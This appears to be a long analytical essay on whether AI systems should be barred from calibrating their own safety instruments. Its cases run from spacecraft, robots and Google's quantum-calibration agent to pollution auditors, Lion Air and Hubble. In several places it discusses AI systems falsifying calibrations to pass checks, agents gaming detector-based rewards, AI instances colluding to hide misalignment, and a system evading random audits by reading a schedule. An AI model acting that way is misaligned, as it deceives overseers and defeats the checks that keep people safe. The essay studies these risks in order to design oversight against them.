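Each lost month now matters more because Voyager 1 is running out of power. In mid-November 2026, it again stopped sending science and engineering data, and controllers were still looking for the cause when Head Topics published *Voyager 1 Becomes First Spacecraft to Reach One Light-Day from Earth*. JPL expected the two Voyagers to have enough power to communicate for another three or four years. A repair as slow as the last one would take 11 to 14 per cent of that time.

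### Heating a camera near Jupiter

The spacecraft Juno orbits Jupiter, where intense radiation damages electronics. Its designers were confident that its camera, JunoCam, would last for eight orbits, and it worked normally for 34. It first showed signs of damage on the 47th. JPL's *NASA Shares How to Save Camera 370-Million-Miles Away Near Jupiter* (2025) describes how the team twice restored the pictures by annealing the camera, which means heating it and letting it cool slowly. Heat can reduce defects in a material such as silicon, but engineers don't fully understand how.

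The evidence pointed to a damaged voltage regulator in the camera's power supply, though the team couldn't be sure from so far away. They first warmed the camera to 25 °C, much hotter than usual, and got several orbits of sharp pictures before the damage returned. By late November 2023 nearly all the images were corrupted, and Juno was due to pass close to Jupiter's volcanic moon Io on 30 December. When software failed to clean up the images, the team turned the heater up as far as it would go.

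Test images barely improved in the first week and became much clearer only days before the encounter with Io. Juno then photographed the moon from 1,500 km with a camera that worked almost as well as it had at launch. The noise came back on Juno's 74th orbit, shortly before JPL published its account.

At 370 million miles, a signal takes about 33 minutes each way, so the team could send a command and hear back in little more than an hour. The heating took more than a week, and an onboard system would also have had to wait for the camera to warm up. It could have saved time by trying the heater sooner, but the team held back because they didn't know whether the treatment would work. More authority on board would not have resolved that uncertainty, although a machine might have taken the risk sooner.

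The narrow ban would not have applied, because no safety check relied on JunoCam. The wide ban would have required a person to approve the heating, for no obvious gain in safety. People could also see whether the repair had worked, because the streaks disappeared from the pictures. That is weaker evidence than a calibration, since a camera can take clean pictures and still record the wrong brightness.

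### Ocean floats that nobody services

Some instruments can go without maintenance for their whole working lives. The international Argo programme has about 4,000 robotic floats drifting through the oceans. Every ten days, a typical float sinks to 2,000 metres, measures temperature and salinity on its way up, and sends the results by satellite. It does this for several years, usually until its battery runs out. Recovering a float generally costs too much, so almost nobody recalibrates the sensors after launch.

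The float's sensor calculates salinity from the water's electrical conductivity, and its readings can drift as the measuring cell ages or organisms grow inside it. Analysts on shore later estimate the error by comparing the float's readings in deep water, where salinity at a given temperature changes very slowly, with measurements from ships and other floats nearby. Suppose a float reports a salinity of 34.75 in a layer where the other instruments find 34.70. If the float agreed with them two years earlier and the gap has grown steadily since, the analysts can subtract 0.05 from the latest reading, 0.025 from those of a year ago and nothing from the earliest. The programme aims for an accuracy of about 0.01.

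This arrangement satisfies even the wide ban and loses almost no measuring time. It works because the programme keeps the original readings and the analysts have other data to compare them with. Like the furnace operator, the analysts have to work out whether a change in the readings is drift or a real change in the ocean. Comparing several neighbouring floats helps, unless they have the same fault. From the mid-2010s, an unusually large number of sensors from one manufacturer began to read too salty. The error was harder to spot because so many floats shared it, and it contributed to a mismatch in estimates of why the sea level was rising.

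The corrected data can take a year or more to appear. That is soon enough for studying decades of climate change, but weather and ocean forecasters use the first version within about a day and have to tolerate some errors. It would also be soon enough for some safety rules. If a rule limited how much of a pollutant a plant could release in a year, an inspector could correct the sensor's readings the following January and still find out whether the plant had broken the rule. But correcting the furnace thermometer's readings months later would not help anyone who had already breathed the toxic gas.

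### When there is no time to ask

Wang and colleagues say that the value of a local decision depends on how much time there is to make it and how long it takes to get help. The same is true of maintenance. If D is the time before a faulty reading causes a serious loss, the operator can wait for permission as long as D is greater than L, the time it takes to get help. For an Argo float, D may be years. For Ingenuity on the ground, it was probably weeks. JunoCam's repair could have waited almost indefinitely if Juno had not been approaching Io, so the deadline can depend on events as much as on the type of instrument.

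Spacecraft designers often lengthen D by including a safe mode, which most craft enter when they detect a serious fault. In safe mode, a craft stops nearly all its work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. A faulty attitude sensor, which measures the direction the craft is facing, can then often be left unrepaired for days. Safe mode reduces the loss caused by the ban in the same way as running the furnace cooler does.

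A spacecraft can't pause its landing to wait for instructions from Earth. The descent from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground takes about seven minutes, and even with Mars at its closest, a message to Earth and an immediate reply would take six minutes. In October 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli was hanging from its parachute when a sensor that measured its rotation reached the top of its range and stayed there for about a second. The navigation software used the faulty reading and calculated that the lander was already below the ground. While still about 3.7 km up, the lander released its parachute early and fired its braking rockets for only a few seconds, then crashed.

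If a ban had required an AI pilot to ask permission before correcting that sensor, the AI could not in practice have corrected it. Yet the lander needed only a simple rule, such as rejecting an altitude below zero while the parachute is open, which engineers could have written and tested before launch. Such rules work for faults that somebody has foreseen. The strongest case for giving an AI system authority over its landing sensors is that it might handle faults nobody foresaw, and the main danger is that it would reject a true warning.

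On an uncrewed lander, the system has little reason to falsify these readings, since a false altitude would probably destroy the craft and end its mission. The operator would also bear most of the loss. A wrong correction would do more harm on a lander with people on board, and the crew could not recalibrate a sensor within a second any more than engineers on Earth could. But during the months of cruise before the landing, the crew could check the sensors and respond within hours.

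## What do robots and quantum processors that calibrate while running lose?

A lander's software might have to correct a sensor once during a descent. Many robots correct theirs several times a second while they are switched on, and quantum processors may soon have to do the same for weeks at a time. These machines have no separate maintenance work that an operator could hand to a technician. What they lose under the maintenance ban therefore depends on how much of their normal operation counts as calibration.

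### Estimating an error on the move

Most mobile robots carry a gyroscope, a sensor that measures how fast they are turning. It has a bias, which means that it reports a slight turn even when it is standing still. The robot works out its heading by adding up the readings, so the bias adds up too. With a bias of 0.01° per second, the heading is wrong by 0.6° after a minute. A robot that is trying to drive straight ahead at speed v then ends up off course by about

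y = ½ · v · b · t²

where b is the bias in radians per second and t is the time. At one metre per second, the robot is 31 cm off course after one minute and 31 m after ten.

A technician could measure the gyroscope's bias before the robot set off, but the bias changes as the sensor warms up. The robot's software therefore estimates it during the drive, often with help from a camera. If the gyroscope reads a turn of 0.6° and a distant wall hasn't moved in the picture, the software attributes most of the difference to bias and subtracts it from later readings.

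Engineers call this state estimation. The software keeps a list of unknown quantities, such as

x = (position, orientation, velocity, gyroscope bias, camera alignment)

and looks for the values that best explain all the sensor readings together. Each new picture can change every item on the list, so there is no moment at which the robot stops navigating and starts calibrating. Robot arms have a similar problem. If a shoulder joint's angle sensor is off by 0.1°, the hand of an arm one metre long is 1.7 mm out of place. An arm that can see a marker on its own hand can estimate that error while it works.

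### One degree at 100 metres

Self-driving cars often use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The car's software needs the exact direction in which the lidar points. If the sensor has turned by an angle θ, an object straight ahead at distance R appears about R · tan θ to one side.

| Misalignment | Position error at 20 m | Position error at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 3 cm | 17 cm |
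| 0.5° | 17 cm | 87 cm |
| 1° | 35 cm | 1.7 m |
| 2° | 70 cm | 3.5 m |

A motorway lane is roughly 3.5 m wide, so an alignment error of 2° makes a car 100 m ahead appear to be in the wrong lane. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) uses this case to explain why the alignment matters for safety. The software may treat an occupied lane as clear, or brake for a car that isn't in its way and surprise the driver behind.

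The detection method relies on the sideways error shrinking as the car gets closer to an object. When a car drives straight towards a signpost, the signpost should stay straight ahead. If the lidar has turned, the signpost seems to slide sideways as the car approaches. Software can therefore detect the fault from ordinary driving data, without another sensor. Under the ban, an AI system could still detect and report the fault, but the car would have to slow down or stop until somebody corrected it.

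Other methods compare the lidar with a camera and correct the difference automatically. As with the furnace, the comparison can't show which of the two is wrong. Tahiraj and colleagues point out that developers usually train these methods to correct the lidar every time. If the camera has been knocked out of place, the software will turn a correctly aligned lidar to match it. They also tested four object-detection models with the lidar turned by 3° and with the camera turned by 3° the other way, which produthe same mismatch. The models did much worse with the turned lidar and only slightly worse with the turned camera. An automatic correction could therefore remove the mismatch while replacing a fairly harmless fault with a dangerous one.

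### What online calibration gains

*OKVIS2-X* (2025) directly compares results with online calibration on and off. The system tracks its own movement with cameras and inertial sensors, and the test used three recordings from a rig with five cameras. With the camera alignment fixed at its starting values, the live estimate of the rig's path was an average of 15.8 cm from the true path. When the software could adjust the alignment as it ran, the error fell by 59 per cent, to 6.5 cm.

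A warehouse robot that has to stay a metre away from people would need a wider guard band without online calibration. If the operator set the guard band at twice the average error, the robot would stay 1.13 m away with online calibration and 1.32 m away without it. In a narrow aisle, the extra 19 cm could mean that the robot has to wait instead of passing a worker.

But the researchers got the best result, an average error of 5.0 cm, by freezing the alignment at the values the software had found. This may overstate how good the frozen values are if the software found them from the same recordings, but it suggests that a good alignment doesn't need constant updating. A technician could enter it once, and the ban would do little harm until something knocked a camera. The robot would then have to wait for a technician, even though it might be able to correct the alignment itself. When the researchers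 shifted the starting alignment by up to 1 cm and 0.3° in ten trial runs, the software brought it back to nearly the same values every time.

Continual updating can also make a calibration worse. *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual Inertial Estimation?* (2026) describes tests in which the software started with an accurate alignment, kept adjusting it, and made it less accurate. The adjustments may have been compensating for other errors, such as a timing mismatch between the sensors or a poor estimate of the bias, but the tests didn't separate these causes.

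*Cal or No Cal?* (2025) gives a related reason to recalibrate only when necessary. Online methods for aligning a lidar and a camera are still less accurate than calibration with a purpose-made target, so an unnecessary recalibration can make a good sensor worse, as technicians sometimes did at Sizewell. The researchers built a system that detects only whether the sensors need recalibrating. It was right about 99 per cent of the time and raised no false alarms in the main tests.

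So the ban would do more harm to gyroscope calibration than to camera alignment. People can recalibrate a camera's alignment, which changes only when something hits the camera, but a gyroscope's bias changes within minutes, too quickly for people to keep correcting it.

### Where does estimation end and calibration begin?

Taken literally, the maintenance ban would forbid robots to do either. Subtracting an estimated bias from a gyroscope's signal is an adjustment to the instrument's software. As with the Mars rover, even the narrow ban applies if people use the robot's estimated position to check that it stays out of a protected area. *OKVIS2-X* can process ten sets of pictures a second on a desktop computer, so a technician who had to approve every update would have to approve 36,000 an hour.

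Exempting quantities that change quickly from the ban would work poorly, because some quantities are hard to classify and speed has little to do with the danger. Tracking a robot's position looks like estimation because the position changes all the time, while correcting its camera's alignment looks like calibration because the alignment almost never changes. Sensor bias falls somewhere in between. A robot that reports being outside a protected area when it is inside has falsified the evidence, even though nobody would call its position a calibration setting.

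Another possibility is to exempt values that the robot loses when it is switched off. Unlike a false offset in a settings file, a false bias that lasts for one drive can't affect next week's inspection. This exemption works for a delivery robot that restarts every morning but not for a machine that runs for months without restarting.

A more practical boundary depends on which data the safety check uses. The robot could estimate whatever it needed for steering, as long as the safety check worked from the raw signals, using software that the AI system couldn't change. The narrow ban would then allow the robot's estimates, because they wouldn't be part of a safety instrument. The safety check would still need a value for the gyroscope's bias, but a fixed program that engineers had tested in advance could supply it. The ban would allow this too, because the AI system wouldn't control the program.

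The program would also have to ignore the AI system's conclusions. In the tests with the accurate alignment, the researchers also fed a neural network's estimate of the camera's motion into conventional estimation software. The network had no access to the alignment setting, but its estimate changed the alignment that the software arrived at, without consistently bringing it closer to the true value.

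### Why a quantum processor can't wait

Quantum processors drift too, and stopping one is much worse than stopping a robot. These processors store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In Google's Willow processors, the qubits are small superconducting circuits controlled by shaped electrical pulses. The best strength and frequency for each pulse change with the temperature of the electronics and with tiny defects in the materials.

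Sivak and Klimov (2026), in *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors*, explain that recalibrating a processor today means terminating the computation. Nobody can save a half-finished quantum computation and reload it later, because reading the qubits destroys the combinations they hold. The furnace loses five days of production when it stops for five days, but a quantum processor that stops on the ninth day of a ten-day calculation loses all nine days of work. If its settings stay accurate for only one day, the calculation can never finish. Google expects useful calculations to run for days or months.

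Engineers could keep calibration separate from the calculation by adding hardware. *Syndrome-based Calibration Using Gate-Error Amplification* (Kamen, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways. The processor can move the information to qubits that are already calibrated, or it can rearrange the calculation around the qubits that need work, which temporarily weakens its protection against errors. Both take extra time and need spare qubits. *ReloQate* (2026) uses the first approach, with software that predicts the error rate in each part of the processor and moves the information to a spare area when the rate gets too high. The wide ban would allow either approach if people then calibrated the empty qubits.

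### The Willow experiment

Google's researchers tried to avoid the extra hardware by letting an AI agent adjust the settings continuously. Their method relies on error correction, which spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. In their main test, 25 qubits hold the information and 24 check them. About once a microsecond, the checking qubits measure whether groups of neighbouring qubits still have the expected relationship, without revealing the information. A detector fires when a check's result changes unexpectedly. A program called a decoder then infers from the pattern of firings which errors probably happened and how to correct them.

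Sivak, Morvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, also used the firings to train the agent. In each round of training, or epoch, the agent typically tries 40 slightly different versions of the settings, and the processor runs about 100,000 cycles of error correction with each. The agent then shifts its settings towards the versions that made the detectors fire least. Each detector responds only to nearby operations, so the agent can learn about many parts of the processor at once.

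To test this, the team made some of the pulses drift. One setting jumped suddenly and others changed gradually. The agent controlled 924 parameters in this test and up to 2,657 in others. The team compared the agent's settings with a fixed set that had been right at the start.

The main measure was the logical error rate, or how often per cycle the stored information ends up wrong despite the decoder's corrections. The agent reduced the average rate by 24 per cent. The team also measured stability, or how little the rate varies over time, using the standard deviation. This fell by a factor of 2.4 with the agent. For example, if the fixed settings gave an average of 4 errors per thousand cycles with a standard deviation of 1.2, the agent's settings would give about 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

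The team also adjusted the decoder, which brought the reduction in the average rate to 31 per cent and the improvement in stability to 3.5-fold. Google quotes the 3.5-fold figure most prominently. It is less realistic than the 2.4-fold figure because the team adjusted the decoder after the experiment, using saved data and the logical error rate, which would not normally be available during a calculation. But the 2.4-fold improvement depends on the drift the team chose to inject. Under natural drift, the agent reduced slow fluctuations by about 4 decibels, a factor of roughly 1.6.

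The agent was useful even without the injected drift. After experts had spent days tuning the processor by hand, the agent lowered the logical error rate by about another 20 per cent. Under the wide ban, the processor would make about 25 per cent more logical errors than it would with the agent, even if experts were always available. In the furnace example, by contrast, a technician who arrived instantly would have prevented almost all of the loss caused by the ban.

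Human approval wouldn't be practical either. At the processor's normal speed, the measurements for an epoch would take about four seconds, so a person who had to approve every change would get about 900 requests an hour, each covering hundreds of settings. The narrow ban wouldn't apply to Willow, because no safety check relies on the processor.

### Steering without a stop

The processor in the experiment repeated a short task, each time preparing a known state afresh and storing it for 25 cycles. If the agent tried a bad setting, it spoiled only a run that could be discarded. The same setting could damage the result of a long calculation, and the experiment didn't show an agent recalibrating a processor in the middle of one.

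Sivak and colleagues examined this problem only in a simulation, with a smaller layout and 41 parameters. They counted the errors caused by the agent's own experimenting as well as those it prevented. The agent did better than fixed settings as long as a full cycle of the drift took at least about 150 epochs, or ten minutes at four seconds per epoch. Their actual equipment took one to ten minutes per epoch, so 150 epochs would have taken between two and a half hours and about a day.

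Faster learning would let the agent follow faster drift. Kamen and colleagues propose repeating a selected operation three times in a row. Two perfect repetitions of this operation cancel out, so three have the same effect as one, but any error in the settings builds up and becomes easier to measure. In their simulations, this cut the number of measurements needed by a factor of about eight and let the processor cope with drift about 1.9 times as fast. The extra repetitions also add some errors to the calculation, but the simulated benefit was larger. If such methods work on real processors, a ban on self-calibration would mean losing more.

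### Fewer errors or poorer detection?

The agent earns its reward when the detectors fire less often. If errors happen at rate p and the detectors catch a share q of them, the detectors fire at a rate of roughly p × q. With p at 10 per cent and q at 90 per cent, that rate is 9 per cent. It would fall to 6.3 per cent if the agent reduced errors to 7 per cent, or if errors stayed at 10 per cent and the detectors caught only 63 per cent of them. This is the same identification problem as the furnace's, but with a product instead of a sum.

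The agent could plausibly affect both. The detectors are made of the same qubits and pulses that the agent adjusts, and some of its parameters change how the processor reads and resets qubits. A detector compares successive results of the same check, so if a checking qubit got stuck on one result, the detector would stop registering changes. Training would reward the agent for a stuck qubit, even though the agent is a fairly simple statistical program that couldn't intend to deceive anyone.

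Sivak and colleagues tested for this possibility. After every five training epochs, they measured the logical error rate separately, which they could do because they knew what state they had stored. If the detectors had been missing more errors, the decoder would have had less information and the logical error rate should have risen. It fell by 24 per cent, so the agent had reduced real errors.

The size of the improvement provides a further test. For small changes, a simple model of the code predicts

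relative change in logical error rate ≈ (d + 1)/2 × relative change in detector firings

where d is the code distance, a measure of how many errors the layout can withstand. For the main layout d is 5, so a 1 per cent drop in firings should come with a drop of about 3 per cent in logical errors. A much smaller drop would suggest that the detectors had become less sensitive. In a run with a larger layout, where d is 7, the two rates improved together as the model predicts. The agent's settings also reduced errors in tests that it hadn't trained on, including longer storage times and smaller groups of qubits.

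During a real calculation, nobody could make this check in the same way. People run the calculation because they don't know the answer, so they generally don't know what state the logical qubits should be in and can't count the logical errors. The agent would still get its reward from the detectors, but people couldn't use the logical error count to confirm that the reward was reliable. For some problems, they could at least check the final answer, as when they multiply the factors a quantum computer finds for a large number, but there may be no such test for a simulated chemical reaction.

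Gong and Hu (2026), in *Provably Efficient Self-Calibrating Quantum Fault Tolerance*, give a partial reason for confidence. They prove that, close to the correct settings and for a broad class of errors, the firing rate is normally lowest at the correct settings and rises with any change the detectors can register. Their algorithm keeps the settings inside this trusted region. If the assumptions hold, an agent confined to the region can't get a better score by moving away from the correct settings. Farther away, the firing rate may have other low points, and the proof doesn't guarantee that those are good settings. Somebody therefore has to calibrate the processor well at the start and keep drift from carrying it out of the region.

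### From 924 parameters to 5,000

Google has since expanded the method. Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues (2026) report in *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* that an agent tuned about 5,000 parameters at once on a 105-qubit Willow processor. They trained it on four different tasks so that it wouldn't improve one at the expense of the others, and its reward still came from the detectors.

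After this tuning, the researchers found a type of error the agent hadn't removed. Occasionally, a qubit heated up into a high-energy state and disturbed the checks around it for about ten cycles. Such bursts can ruin a long operation, but they are rare, so preventing them would probably do little to lower the average firing rate, which is what the agent minimises. The team identified the cause by modelling the hardware and measuring the qubits directly, then redesigned the error-correction circuit so that every qubit was reset regularly. After 60 cycles, the new circuit's error probability was about a hundred times lower than the standard one's.

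## Who else can do the calibration, and how reliable are they?

An operator who adopts the maintenance ban needs someone else to maintain the safety instruments. The main candidates are the operator's own technicians, an outside calibration laboratory, the regulator and a second AI system. They differ in price, speed and whom they are independent of. The operator's technicians have no reason to help the furnace's AI system deceive anyone, but they may share the operator's interest in keeping production going.

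The figures in this table are invented for the furnace.

| Calibrator | Cost of one calibration | Response delay | Independent of the AI system? | Independent of the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's technician | $200 | An hour, or overnight | Yes, unless the system writes the work orders or service records | No |
| Outside laboratory | $1,000 | Five days | Yes, unless the system chooses the laboratory | Partly, since the operator usually pays |
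| Regulator | $2,000 | Several weeks | Yes | Mostly |
| Second AI system | $20, plus the equipment | Minutes | Only under strict conditions | Depends on who trains and runs it |

The operator's technician looks cheap only while there is other work to do. Keeping a technician on site day and night takes about five full-time employees. At $80,000 each, they would cost $400,000 a year, which is more than the operator loses if the furnace waits five days for every repair. A site with twenty furnaces could easily justify the staff.

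An outside laboratory has better reference standards and handles many instruments of the same type, so it may recognise a fault a local technician has never seen. The operator can shorten the wait by keeping a calibrated spare thermometer for a technician to fit.

Because a regulator could hardly visit every furnace 18 times a year, it is better placed to choose the calibrators and check a sample of their work. The best experiment on the subject used roughly this arrangement.

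### Auditors who worked for the polluters

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the High Court decided that inspections were failing and ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors. An auditor visits each of these plants for about a day in each of three seasons a year to measure its pollution, and then reports to the regulator.

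Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about $480 on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. This was despite rules that an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work, and that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

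The trial covered 473 plants. About half came under new rules, and the researchers assigned each of these an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

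The repeat visits showed how unreliable the auditors were under the old rules. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported only 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking too good. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty.

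Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants with the new rules. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement, because the same people, with the same training and equipment, gave different readings depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most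 likely to be punished, and Duflo and colleagues connect the two. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent over.

The trial introduced all the new rules together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at about $7,300.

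An outside laboratory that calibrates the furnace thermometer is in much the same position as the auditors, although they were measuring pollution rather than calibrating sensors. If the operator can change laboratories whenever it dislikes a certificate, the laboratory has a reason to find small errors or none. The problem is worse if the operator has handed purchasing to the AI system, which could then choose the most lenient laboratory without touching the thermometer. Someone other than the operator or the AI system should choose the laboratory, and a sample of the calibrations should be repeated without warning.

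The repeat check has to come soon because the thermometer can drift by up to 0.1 °C a day. After ten days, a check would still expose a false correction of 3 °C, but it couldn't distinguish one of 1 °C from ordinary drift.

### A sensor that passed its tests

A calibrator with no motive to lie can still make a mistake. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

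The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, which used a small vane to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Xtra Aerospace, an outside repair shop in Florida, had received the left sensor for maintenance in 2017. Mechanics fitted it to the aircraft the day before the crash, and shortly after take-off its reading differed from the right sensor's by 21 degrees (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). Flight-control software called MCAS relied on the left sensor alone. The false reading made the nose appear much too high, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

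Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that the shop had miscalibrated the sensor. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes a test of how this could have happened. The sensor contains two resolvers, devices that turn the vane's position into an electrical signal. A technician sets each resolver by turning it until a separate instrument displays about 45°. A switch on that instrument controls whether it displays the true angle or the angle relative to a chosen starting point, much as kitchen scales can be set to zero with a bowl on them.

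The investigators chose a starting point of 25°, left the switch in the relative position and followed the manual. When the display showed 45°, the true angle was 70°. Both resolvers had the same 25-degree error over the vane's whole range, yet the sensor passed the calibration and the manual's return-to-service tests. A second demonstration, at Collins Aerospace, gave the same result. The size of such an error is essentially random, so the switch could explain the 21 degrees, but the tests don't show that it was the cause.

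The sensor's two outputs would have agreed, because the technician had set both with the same instrument. The right-hand sensor disagreed with the left one, but by then the aircraft was in the air. Comparing nuclear transmitters could likewise fail to reveal an error if technicians calibrated them with the same faulty test equipment.

The mechanics had to test the sensor after fitting it, which should have given them another chance to catch the error, but the investigators couldn't establish that they had tested it properly. The US Federal Aviation Administration revoked the shop's certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out, almost a year after the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Until then, the shop had been both independent of the airline and officially approved.

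The case also shows a weakness of keeping a spare on the shelf. A mistake made in 2017 had no effect until October 2018, when somebody needed the sensor in a hurry. A quick check of the sensor against a second thermometer before the furnace goes back into use would catch a large error of this kind.

### The device that everyone trusted

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990 with a badly shaped main mirror. Perkin-Elmer, the contractor, had polished the glass to match an optical test device called a reflective null corrector, and a lens in that device was 1.3 mm out of place. As a result, the mirror was too flat away from its centre, an error ten times the permitted size.

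NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) explains how the lens probably ended up in the wrong position. A technician positioned it by bouncing light off the end of a measuring rod. A cap over the rod had a small hole for the light and a coating to stop the cap from reflecting. Some of the coating had broken away near the hole, so the light bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The lens then couldn't reach the position the measurement called for, so somebody fitted spacers to move it further.

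Two other devices showed that something was wrong. One simulated the reflection from a perfect mirror, and the other tested the real mirror using only lenses. Perkin-Elmer's staff dismissed both results because they considered these devices less accurate than the reflective null corrector. The corrector was designed to be accurate to 0.01 of a wavelength of light, and the other two were accurate to 0.14 and 0.02. But the mirror's error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, so either device was accurate enough to confirm it.

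The staff seem to have confused two purposes of a second instrument. Neither of the other devices was accurate enough to guide the final polishing, but a crude instrument can still catch a large mistake. The furnace operator could check the main thermometer, accurate to 0.5 °C, against a cheap one accurate to 2 °C. The cheap one would be no use for setting the offset, but if the two differed by more than 2.5 °C, at least one would be outside its specification. The operator should then find out which before assuming it was the cheap one.

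NASA's investigators found that the organisation had made the error easy to ignore. Perkin-Elmer's quality inspectors reported to the telescope's project manager, who was under heavy pressure over cost and deadlines. Engineering managers kept inspectors from both the company and NASA out of important areas, and the room where staff assembled the test devices had a coded lock. Some people in the optical workshop were deeply worried about the conflicting results, but nobody outside their division learned of their concern. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror by different methods, but nobody used it to check the first.

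Similar habits could make a furnace technician's independence worthless. If the technician reports to the production manager, the manager won't welcome a calibration that would stop the furnace for a day. It would help if the technician answered to someone who isn't responsible for output, and if the plant decided in advance how large a disagreement between thermometers must stop the furnace. Otherwise, people under pressure to maintain output will decide which thermometer to believe.

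### Nobody inspects their own work

Airlines deal with part of this problem by having one person do a job and another inspect it. Each US airline lists its required inspection items, which are the maintenance tasks that could endanger an aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part. A mechanic who does one of these tasks may not inspect it, under *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The rule also requires inspectors to be suitably trained, qualified and authorised.

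Inspectors also work under an inspection unit, and a company that does both inspections and other maintenance must keep the two organisationally separate, according to the eCFR. If similar rules had applied to Hubble's test equipment, the inspectors would have been harder to shut out. Inspectors generally need a personal licence too, although eCFR's *§ 121.378 Certificate requirements* exempts approved repair stations outside the country.

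This is a milder form of separation of duties than the maintenance ban. A mechanic may repair the sensor but not certify the repair. For the furnace, it would let the AI system calibrate the thermometer as long as a person inspected the result before the furnace restarted. That would save some of the technician's time but shorten the wait only a little, since the furnace would still be idle until the inspector came.

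Reliable industry figures for the cost of these inspections are hard to find, but the cost is mainly the second person's time and any delay while the job waits for them. If an inspector already on site spent an hour on each furnace calibration, at $100 an hour, the 18 calibrations would cost an extra $1,800 a year. If a second person had to travel each time, the extra cost could be as much as $18,000. A remote station with only one technician could follow the rule only by flying somebody in or inspecting by video.

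The benefit can be worth much more than $1,800. Sizewell's error rate implies one bad calibration a year, and an inspector who caught four out of five mistakes would reduce that to about one every five or six years. But an inspector who repeated the technician's measurement in the same faulty indium cell would get the same wrong answer. At the Florida repair shop, a second person using the same instrument with the switch in the same position would also have passed the sensor. A second person guards against carelessness and dishonesty, but detecting an error in the equipment requires a second reference standard.

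### A second AI system

A second AI system with its own robot arm and reference cell could calibrate the thermometer within minutes, at any hour. The ban's wording would allow this, since it only forbids a system from maintaining its own safety instruments. Whether the arrangement would also serve the ban's purpose depends on how likely the two systems are to go wrong together.

Suppose the second system enters the offset, and the furnace's own system works out what it would have expected and raises an alarm if they disagree. Each would arrive at the same dangerously wrong offset one time in a hundred. The wrong offset goes unnoticed only if both make the mistake, which happens with probability

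p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each system, here 0.01, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one system's mistakes give no hint of the other's, and 1 means that they always make the same ones.

| Correlation between the errors | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

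Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.1, the pair fail together about eleven times as often as they would if independent. An operator would also struggle to measure the correlation, because joint failures are rare and leave no disagreement to investigate.

The errors of two copies of the same model would probably have a correlation close to 1 for many kinds of mistake. Different models can also share errors if their developers trained them on similar data or the operator gives them the same information. For example, two different AI systems will both miscorrect an accurate thermometer if they rely on the same outdated model of the furnace's insulation. The second system avoids this error if it puts the probe in its own indium cell, because indium freezes at the same temperature regardless of the insulation model. The first system must not have access to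 the cell or the calibration records, just as when a technician does the calibration.

Collusion is harder to rule out than shared error. GPT-5.6 Sol, as mentioned earlier, has tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Cutting the connection between the two systems helps, but they might be able to collude without exchanging messages. If the operator rewards both for the furnace's output, both gain when the thermometer reads low, and each can reasonably expect the other to leave that error alone. This would be especially easy for copies of one model, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself.

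The second system should therefore gain nothing from production. Choosing a different developer does not ensure this, and the cheating tests found misconduct in models from several companies. Letting two AI systems calibrate each other's safety instruments is also risky, because they could exchange favours.

The operator could adopt a better reward based on the Gujarat rules, scoring the second system on how closely its calibrations match those of a technician who repeats a random fifth of them with a separate reference standard. With 18 calibrations a year, the technician would make about four visits, costing roughly $4,000 instead of $18,000. A system that falsified every calibration would have an 11 per cent chance of avoiding a check in its first ten calibrations and a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one all year. A single false calibration would go unchecked four times out of five, so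 the checks would deter repeated falsification much better than a single instance. The checks would fail if the system could tell in advance which calibrations the technician would repeat, for example by reading the booking calendar.

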